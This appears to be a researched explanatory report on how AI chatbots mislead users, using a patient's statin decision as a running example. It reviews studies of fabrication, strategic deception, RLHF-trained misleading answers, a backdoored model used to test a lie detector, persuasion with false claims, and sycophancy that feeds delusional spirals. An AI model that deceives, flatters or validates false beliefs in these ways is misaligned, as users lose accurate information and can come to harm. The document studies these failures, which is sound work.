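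## In what ways can an AI partner mislead or deceive?

In most of the experiments on wrong answers, researchers chose the AI's errors in advance. Outside the laboratory nobody does this, and the patient's chatbot could mislead her about statins in at least six ways.

| Kind | In the statin decision | What she could notice | What would have to be true of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The chatbot overestimates her risk because her records still list her as a smoker | A wrong fact about herself, if the reply shows what went into the estimate | It had bad information or reasoned badly, and nothing favoured this particular mistake |
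| Fabrication | It cites a trial in women over 55 that does not exist | A search for the trial finds nothing | It lacked the information and produced plausible text anyway |
| Selective truth | It describes people who had muscle pain on statins, but not how many had the same pain on a dummy pill | Very little, unless she asks what is missing or reads another source | Her wording, the company's instructions or the training favoured one side |
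| Persuasive framing | It calls the statin "a lifelong drug to fix a number on a chart" | Loaded wording, especially if she asks for the best case on the other side | Something other than informing her shaped the wording |
| False explanation | It gives five trials as its reasons, but her remark that she dislikes pills decided the answer | Nothing in one reply, but perhaps a different answer if she asks again without the remark | The reasons it gives are not what produced the answer |
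| Strategic deception | It presents a supplement as equal to a statin in order to sell it | Perhaps that its advice keeps leading to a purchase | It has information that the claim is false, and makes the claim because her believing it serves some goal |

The kinds overlap, since a fabricated trial can also be part of a one-sided argument. They are hard to tell apart because the patient can't see what is in the last column. Suppose she reads that a supplement lowers cholesterol as much as a statin. The model may have learned this from a seller's website, made it up to fill a gap, or produced it because the company running the chatbot instructed it to sell the supplement. The patient can't find out which, but the company easily could by changing one circumstance at a time, for example by removing the instruction and seeing whether the claim disappears.

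False explanations deserve particular care because many models now write out steps of reasoning before they answer. If the chatbot shows her these steps, she will read them as a record of how it reached its advice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to how recent models reach their answers. She can still use the steps as an argument, whatever process produced them. If one gives a figure for her risk, she can check the figure and whether the conclusion follows. But she shouldn't conclude much from what the steps leave out, because her dislike of pills may have swayed the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it.

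### Does deception require intent?

On the traditional view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something the deceiver believes is false. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind and contrasts deception with hallucination, which it treats as unintended error.

The best argument for requiring intent is that it affects what else the listener should believe. An honest source's mistakes don't depend on whether anyone is likely to check, but a swindler lies where a check is unlikely and tells the truth elsewhere. Ten accurate answers from a swindler about cholesterol would therefore be a poor reason to trust the eleventh, about the supplement. However, it is hard to show that a language model has beliefs and intentions at all. Yeo and colleagues instructed a model to write deceptive messages for an experiment,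 so the clearest intentions involved were the researchers'.

Animals mislead each other without any obvious need for intentions. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett describe female *Photuris* fireflies that imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. Cuckoo chicks get other birds to feed them by exaggerating the signals of hungry young. In Spain, where cuckoo chicks have orange mouths, rufous bush chats bring more food to their own chicks when the chicks' mouths are dyed orange. The dye makes no difference to reed warblers in England, which respond to recordings of cuckoo begging calls instead. A cuckoo chick doesn't need to know what a reed warbler believes to give these signals, because it gives them as a result of earlier cuckoos that did so getting more food and leaving more offspring.

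On a signalling account of deception, an AI deceives if it produces misleading signals because they succeed in misleading people. Training could bring this about much as natural selection does. If people approve of false answers that look right, training on their approval makes such answers more likely. This account is useful because researchers can test it without first settling what a model believes. To count a falsehood as deception, they still have to show that the system produces it *because* people believe it.

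Others say that models are indifferent to truth. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in *On Bullshit* that a liar must pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true so long as it makes the right impression. The best argument for applying this to language models is that they produce true and false sentences by the same process of choosing likely words. When the chatbot invents a trial, it isn't necessarily hiding anything. But models have been found to assign higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference. Frankfurt's bullshitter also wants to make an impression, and it is unclear whether a model wants anything.

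The choice between these accounts mainly affects how to respond to an invented trial. If the invention is a lie, researchers should look inside the model for signs that it withheld the truth. If training selected for it, they should examine what the training rewarded. If it comes from indifference to the truth, they should tie answers to sources and stop rewarding guesses. All three accounts could be right about different cases, but the patient is left with the same false belief in each.

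### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to show that training can select misleading answers, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for training on human approval.) They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories. For each story question, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. Because human approval is expensive to collect, they replaced it on the story task with a second model trained on people's judgments. For programs, they used whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

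People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They approved of the later answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and by 18 points for programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

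In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this result and found problems that weaken the evidence. The software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that stood in for human approval had not seen the story at all, so it had no basis for rewarding correct answers. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could improve little except how convincing its arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

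They tested only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also changed several things at once. When they kept the newer model but again cut text from the stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as approval rose. The original pattern may therefore have depended on the older model or other details, as well as on the missing text.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the story from the approval model on purpose, because people who rate answers don't have time to check long articles, and that cutting texts short is common where computing power is limited. The point about raters is fair, since someone rating an answer about statins is unlikely to read the trials first. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the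 model that had to answer, which could then only guess.

The experiment shows that approval training can produce convincing falsehoods when neither the model nor the judge has access to the truth, but not that ordinary training usually does so. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that some systems in public use have learned to mislead after developers trained them on user feedback.

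Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and the result bears on the argument about intent. The detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the approval-trained models. Perhaps these models had no hidden knowledge for it to find. A method for catching lies may miss falsehoods that a model produces because they have been convincing in the past.

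### Persuasion and accuracy

A much larger study gives better evidence that selecting for an effect on people can make a model less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

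Conversations with an AI model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Of eight sets of instructions, telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average.

Many of the claims the AI presented as facts were false. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also had software choose from at least 12 possible replies, based only on which one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made conversations with openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

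Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. In the average condition, conversations contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

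Still, the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they also found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. More likely, a model required to produce 25 facts runs out of good ones. If so, the false claims are a by-product of selecting for dense argument, and don't count as deception even on the signalling account.

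Yeo and colleagues found that invented evidence can itself give an advantage. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write short arguments about ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism, using one of eight deceptive strategies. The strategies involved stating falsehoods, concealing relevant information or using misleading language, much like the fabrication, selective truth and framing in the statin case. The 602 participants each read ten arguments, half of them against their own view.

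When an argument opposed the reader's view, two strategies changed opinions more than honest arguments did. Inventing or cherry-picking evidence moved people in the intended direction 70% of the time. Exploiting uncertainty, for example by demanding proof that a claim is false, did so 57% of the time. The researchers picked topics on which many people were neutral, so these figures would probably be lower for firmly held beliefs.

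The two studies made different comparisons, which helps explain their apparent disagreement. Yeo and colleagues compared invented evidence with a single factual message, and a writer can make an invented figure as dramatic as they like. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model told to fabricate with one told to supply as much evidence as it could, and the model told to fabricate was barely less accurate.

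Ten other people thought aloud while reading such arguments, and their comments help explain why weak evidence can persuade. One thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but found the situation plausible without it. Another, who had strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, became neutral despite also doubting the figures. People can reject a detail but still believe the story it supports. For example, the patient might dismiss a claim that half of all statin users suffer severe muscle damage but still come away thinking that severe damage is common.

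### Explanations that support a false claim

A false claim can be more convincing when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from GPT-3 and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. Danry and colleagues call feedback deceptive whenever it supports the wrong answer, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.

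A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. Most of the effect therefore came from the label, at least for these headlines.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though this need not mean that falsehood is more persuasive than truth. People who already rate a headline roughly correctly have little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation agrees with them, but a false explanation can shift it a long way. Yeo and colleagues likewise found much larger shifts when an argument opposed the reader's opinion.

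Explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they did not logically support the label. The patient can therefore check the logic of an explanation even if she can't verify the facts. For example, even if many people on statins report muscle pain, that doesn't establish that statins cause it.

It is less clear whether knowing about a subject protects people. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that people who called themselves knowledgeable were more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation, but Yeo and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with a topic were harder to sway. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Yeo and colleagues asked about familiarity before people read the argument, while Danry and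 colleagues asked about knowledge after the feedback, when a false explanation may already have made people feel well informed.

The earlier version included trivia questions, and one of its printed examples is mislabeled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The main results don't depend on this item, but it shows how easily researchers who run such experiments can mislabel their own material.

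Accurate feedback in the same experiment moved beliefs towards the truth, with or without an explanation. In a 2026 study by Jones and colleagues, students also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones when a chatbot argued with them. An AI can therefore correct false beliefs in the same ways it can create them. Persuasion does not always reduce accuracy, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

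### Exploitation without a deceiving mind

Some devices exploit people's thinking although nobody would credit them with beliefs. Timms and Spurrett's main example is the slot machine. They use *scaffolding* for any outside structure that changes the mental demands of a task. A wall planner, for instance, turns the problem of finding two free days in a row into a quick glance. Such scaffolding is benign if it serves the person doing the task. It is *hostile* if it meets four conditions:

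- It changes the mental demands of a task.
- It does so in a way that undermines the interests of the person doing the task.
- This serves the interests of someone else.
- Whoever benefits has some influence over where the structure is or how it works.

The last condition rules out cases where someone benefits from the harm only by accident. Suppose a scheduling app wastes so much of someone's time that a competitor beats them to a contract. The app is bad scaffolding, but it is hostile only if the competitor helped cause this, perhaps by recommending the app in the hope that it would happen.

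A gambler has to decide whether to keep playing. The reels on early mechanical slot machines helped, because a player could watch the symbols go by and get some idea of the odds. If each of three reels has 20 positions and one jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000.

On later machines, a random number generator decides the outcome and the reels only display it. In 1984 an inventor named Telnaes patented a way to assign many more of the generator's numbers to some reel positions than to others. Suppose each of three reels has 64 numbers and only one of them leads to the jackpot symbol. The chance of a jackpot falls to 1 in 64³, or 1 in 262,144, while the reels look the same. If six numbers lead to each of the blanks on either side of the jackpot symbol, the reel will also stop one step away from it 12 times as often as on it. If every position were equally likely,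 it would do so only twice as often. Several studies have found that such near misses keep people playing, though some researchers dispute the effect.

In the patent, Telnaes wrote that it was important for players to perceive a greater chance of winning than the machine offered.

Casinos also adapt to individual players. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each player could lose before wanting to stop, and to send a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before that point. Valuable players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to subtler rewards, such as credits that appear directly on the machine. The casino wants people to play longer and controls the machine, so the reels and the tracking software don't need to intend anything for this to work.

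The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common, because shared resources are a poor way to exploit people. Someone who falsifies a subway map can't choose who will rely on it and has little to gain when they get lost. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino profits from anyone who walks in and can follow each player closely. They add that phones give companies similar knowledge and control without a building. A chatbot can provide more of both, since the patient types her worries into it.

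Spurrett takes the argument further in *The Extended Cuckoo*. A cuckoo has to manipulate its host through the host's senses, but people who do part of their thinking with outside tools can also be manipulated through those tools. A chatbot that compares ten trials for a patient can influence her conclusion by how it weighs them, before she reads anything. This concern applies whether or not the chatbot is part of her mind.

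Suppose a company tunes a chatbot to keep people talking. The chatbot clearly changes the demands of the patient's task. The company chooses what to train for, so it has the required influence even if no employee can predict which replies will work. It also benefits if longer conversations bring in more advertising or subscriptions. But harm can't be assumed. A fourth evening of questions helps the patient if it uncovers a conflict with another drug she takes, but harms her if it only adds worries that bring her back for a fifth. To find out which is typical, the company could randomly assign people to the tuned or untuned version and compare how long they talk and how well they decide.

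Meta plans to charge businesses when its agent Muse helps them complete a sale, which would give Meta both an interest in the user's choice and influence over it. An agent can earn such a fee by recommending exactly what the user needs, but the arrangement would become hostile if the fee led the agent to recommend something worse for her than it otherwise would. In contrast, a company that instructs a health chatbot to present the company's supplement as equal to a statin meets all four conditions if patients act on the advice and do worse as a result, even if the model had no information about the supplement beyond the instruction.

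An ordinary invented trial is not hostile scaffolding, because nobody gains from it. A confident tone is harder to classify. Suppose a developer knows that its model sounds too confident, but leaves it that way because users prefer it. The developer benefits from unwarranted trust that it could reduce by changing the training. Under Timms and Spurrett's conditions, the tone would then be hostile to any user who makes worse decisions because of it, even if none of the false answers was deliberate.

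## How can an agreeable AI entrench a false belief?

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even when nobody profits from it and every sentence in its replies is true. Suppose the patient wrongly suspects that changing her diet would lower her cholesterol as much as a statin would. She tells the chatbot, and it replies with a true account of someone whose cholesterol fell sharply on a new diet. This makes her surer, so the next evening she states her view more firmly and gets a second account. By the end of the week she has seven. She treats them as seven separate reasons to believe her theory, but the chatbot chose each one to fit what she had typed. If she had started with the opposite guess, it might have found seven accounts of failed diets.

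### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, shows what goes wrong. In words, a hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than it is overall. In symbols,

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data *d*, *P*(*h* | *d*) is its probability afterwards, and *P*(*d* | *h*) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The patient asks herself how likely she would be to come across a success story if her theory were true. She should ask how likely this chatbot would be to show her one after reading her opinion. If it would find one whether or not the theory is true, the story should not change her mind at all.

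Batista and Griffiths model a person who follows the rule perfectly but treats the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. She starts with some data *d*₀ and states a guess. They assume that her chance of stating a hypothesis equals her confidence in it, so if she is 60% sure of A, she states A 60% of the time. An unbiased source would draw new examples from the world, whatever her guess. Her beliefs would then settle on the hypothesis that best predicts the world, which is the true one if she is considering it. A sycophantic source instead draws the examples one would expect if her guess were right.

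Because her guesses follow her beliefs and the examples follow her guesses, the chatbot shows her each possible example *d*₁ exactly as often as her own beliefs predict, which is *P*(*d*₁ | *d*₀). Her average belief after one example is therefore

Σ [*P*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *P*(*h* | *d*₀) / *P*(*d*₁ | *d*₀)] × *P*(*d*₁ | *d*₀) = *P*(*h* | *d*₀)

The sum is over all possible examples, and the part in square brackets is her belief after she updates on a given example using Bayes' rule. The two copies of *P*(*d*₁ | *d*₀) cancel, and the remaining terms add up to the belief she started with.

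Suppose 100 people each think hypothesis A is 60% likely and hypothesis B is 40% likely. A certain kind of example has an 80% chance of turning up if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. Sixty people state A, and the chatbot shows 48 of them this example. Forty state B, and eight of them see it. Those 56 people become 86% sure of A, while the other 44 drop to 27%. The average is still 60%, and the calculation is the same whichever hypothesis is true. After many rounds, about 60 people are almost certain of A and 40 of B. Each feels that the evidence has settled the matter, but the group has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true.

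The exact balance depends on the assumption about how people choose what to say. If all 100 people stated A because it was their favourite, their average belief in A would rise to 74% after one example, again whether or not A is true.

### The hidden-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with their hidden-rule task, in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. Their 557 participants first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Some chatbots were told to confirm or refute the person's guess. Another drew sequences from a random list, another was told to validate the person enthusiastically, and the last was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

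| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Refuted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Validated enthusiastically | 11.8% | |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and ended up slightly more confident. The gap in discovery rates is far too large to be chance, although the comparison was exploratory and didn't test one of the study's main predictions.

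Some of the planned comparisons gave weaker results. The difference in discovery between confirming and refuting chatbots, the most direct test of the theory, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the refuting one only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.043). The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths call the two equivalent, but their definition of equivalence allowed a gap in discovery of up to 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's entire rate of 5.9%.

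The evidence about confidence is much stronger. Even among people who never found the rule, those who used the confirming chatbot gained 10.5 points of confidence, while those who used the refuting one lost 15.8.

Random sequences helped twice as much as deliberate refutations, and one likely reason is that a refutation can be too narrow. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", whereas a random sequence can rule out both. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. But even if everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the random group would still have found it.

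The task took about five minutes and had little at stake. Participants couldn't test their own sequences, unlike people in Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, on which the task was based. A patient who can ask "what would show that I'm wrong?" can seek evidence against a belief in a way the participants couldn't.

### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

One might hope that a chatbot restricted to true statements would be safe, or that people would be safe once they knew about sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested both hopes in a simulation. The user wants to know which of two answers is true, and each round of conversation has four steps:

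1. The user states one of the answers, choosing each as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts from the world. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

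The chatbot isn't given the true answer and isn't designed to push the user toward either one. In the basic version, the user assumes every reply is an impartial report.

Each fact that supports an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An undecided user starts at even odds, so after *n* more confirmations than refutations the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1. Eleven net confirmations raise her confidence to 98.9%, and twelve raise it to 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when she becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

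Now suppose she has just stated the falsehood. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that can report only true facts reports a supporting one whenever at least one of the two facts supports the falsehood. Neither does 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so in the other 64% of cases the chatbot reports a true fact that pushes her further towards the false belief.

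Her own doubts protect her at first. When she states the truth instead, the same chatbot reports a fact for the falsehood only 16% of the time. While she is undecided she states each answer equally often, and the average of 64% and 16% is 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But if she believes the falsehood with probability *p*, the chance that the next fact supports it is

0.16 + 0.48*p*

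which is more than half once *p* passes 71%. Three net confirmations take her from undecided to 77%. From there the next fact is more likely to push her further into the error than out of it.

There is no such tipping point with an impartial chatbot. If the conversation went on forever, an undecided user's chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood would be (2/3)¹², or slightly under 1%. With a chatbot that always picks the most agreeable true fact, the chance would be about 15%.

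Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1. They also simulated a forewarned user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates π from how often they agree with her.

| | Trusting user | Forewarned user |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot can fabricate** | Spirals increase with π, from almost none to half of all users | Far fewer spirals, but clearly more than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.1 to 0.5. They become rarer from 0.6 upwards |
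| **Chatbot reports only true facts** | Fewer spirals than with fabrication, but still an increase, even at π = 0.1 | Fewer spirals than for a trusting user, but a clear increase from π = 0.2 upwards |

The figure is one half because a chatbot that always invents agreeable evidence gives the user no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever answer they happened to state first. Trusting users also spiraled more often with a chatbot that invented agreeable facts than with one that invented facts at random, so sycophancy did them more harm than fabrication alone.

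A chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous to a forewarned user than one that could fabricate. She can recognize a fabricating chatbot by its constant agreement, and she learns to ignore it. A chatbot that reports only true facts must sometimes report an unwelcome one, so its selective reporting is harder to distinguish from chance. Warning the user and limiting the chatbot to true facts still helped a great deal compared with doing neither.

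It is uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of 50% to 70%, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues that counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic. In most of those cases, the model did not abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and the figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone. I would therefore treat the simulation as showing that the mechanism works, not as a forecast of how many people it affects.

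### What the models leave out

Some people could resist better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit, because some human failings are protective. Twelve confirmations would not persuade a stubborn person, or one who gives no weight to anecdotes. Other failings make people easier to mislead. The simulated user receives a new fact each time, but a real user may count the same fact again when the chatbot rewords it.

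The question also has only two answers, so anyone who moves away from the false one moves towards the true one. When more answers are possible, a person can replace one false belief with another. For example, someone who stops believing that her diet will replace the statin may start believing that a supplement will.

The most important omission is what the user learns outside the conversation. Suppose she is so sure of the falsehood that she states it every time, and the chatbot always picks an agreeable true fact. Each reply moves her 0.28 of a step further into the error on average (0.64 − 0.36), while an impartial fact from elsewhere moves her back 0.20 of a step. One outside fact per reply would therefore not be enough to correct her belief, but two would.

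A single strong piece of evidence can do more. Twelve net confirmations multiply the odds that the patient is right by about 130, and one observation that is 130 times more likely if she is wrong cancels all of them. If she changes her diet for three months and a repeat blood test shows almost no change, that evidence is nearly that strong, and nobody selected it to please her. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model, in which strong and authentic outside evidence can overcome the feedback and restore an accurate belief.

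Other people help in the same way if they have evidence of their own. A husband who has read only the chatbot's replies adds no new evidence, even if he sincerely agrees. People can also form such loops without AI. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who flatter a powerful boss, and adolescent friends who validate each other's negative thoughts until both become more anxious.

Memory features could make the loop considerably stronger. The simulated chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just stated, so whenever she voices a doubt, it looks for evidence to support the doubt. Suppose it stored her first opinion and kept choosing true facts to fit that. Users who first stated the falsehood would then get a fact supporting it 64% of the time in every round, and almost all of them would end up more than 99% confident in it. About half of all users who started undecided would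 reach that level, compared with 15% without the memory. Real memory features are less rigid, and one that also recorded the user's doubts might help her.

The simulated chatbot also behaves the same way throughout a conversation, whereas records of real conversations suggest that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones.

### Attitudes and quarrels

Experiments with people confirm that agreement from a chatbot makes them surer of themselves, though mostly on questions where it is hard to say who is right. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first reported, for example, how much they supported gun control and how certain they were.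 The researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions.

According to Batista and Griffiths' summary of the results, people held more extreme attitudes with more certainty after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and more often as "better than average". A more extreme view on gun control isn't necessarily false, but people can't all have become more intelligent in a few minutes. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' concern about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

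In one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

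The effects were larger when another 1,605 people read disputes from a Reddit forum and imagined themselves as the person the community had judged to be in the wrong. Neither a warm, human-like style nor the belief that the advice came from a person made a significant difference, but the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the Bayesian account, in which agreement misleads people because they take it for independent evidence.

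In the imagined disputes, at least, the comparison chatbot sided with the community against the participant, so some of the gap may come from people who lowered their opinion of themselves after being criticised. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some people may have been correct to feel more justified. The researchers also measured whether people were willing to apologise, not whether they did.

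In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may help explain the effect. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

### How sycophantic are the models?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what people have done. When the Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases on average. The community's moral judgments can be wrong, but forging a signature is hard to defend, and when people described harmful actions like that or lying about a document, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

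In the best-known failure, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it agreed with obviously incorrect claims. Jittham (2026) recounts this episode in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* and tests six models on whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The models changed 15% to 34% of their answers when the user replied "I think you're wrong" and asserted the opposite, compared with 4% to 11% when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering changed their answers about as often as models that did not.

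These figures should be read with caution. Jittham reports that on average the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of cases and from wrong to right in 6.1%. With only two possible answers, accuracy should then have fallen by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The models were also only about 60% accurate to begin with, and giving weight to another opinion is much more reasonable when a model is close to guessing than when it can answer reliably.

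None of these measurements covers the newest models. The six models Jittham tested include GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025. Batista and Griffiths used the newer GPT-5.1, but their task measured which examples it chose, not how readily it gave way. The rates from older models can't show whether a chatbot in December 2026 is more or less sycophantic.

### What large collections of conversations show

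In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read and classify the conversations. One category, "reality distortion potential", covers conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs about the world. In severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

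They found severe cases in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship because of it. Both rates are low, but the researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. When they also counted moderate cases and conversations in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and wellness, and under 1% for software development.

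These conversations developed much like the loop in the Bayesian models. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built a larger claim on it. The most common cause of distortion was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, Claude answered suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The distortions were most often about what another person thinks or feels, which is hard to check because the chatbot has only the user's account, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

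Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Such conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

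The rates are rough. More than 95% of Claude's classifications were within one severity level of human judgments, but severe conversations are so rare that mislabelling even a small share of moderate cases as severe could change the severe total a lot. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that grows over many conversations. It would also miss anyone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude.

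### Inside a delusional spiral

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, in some cases through their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half of the people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One person died by suicide.

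More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another, a step that a memory feature automates.

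The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these chatbots were more sycophantic than chatbots usually are. The total also includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said, as a good listener would, so an ordinary conversation about planning a holiday might score fairly high.

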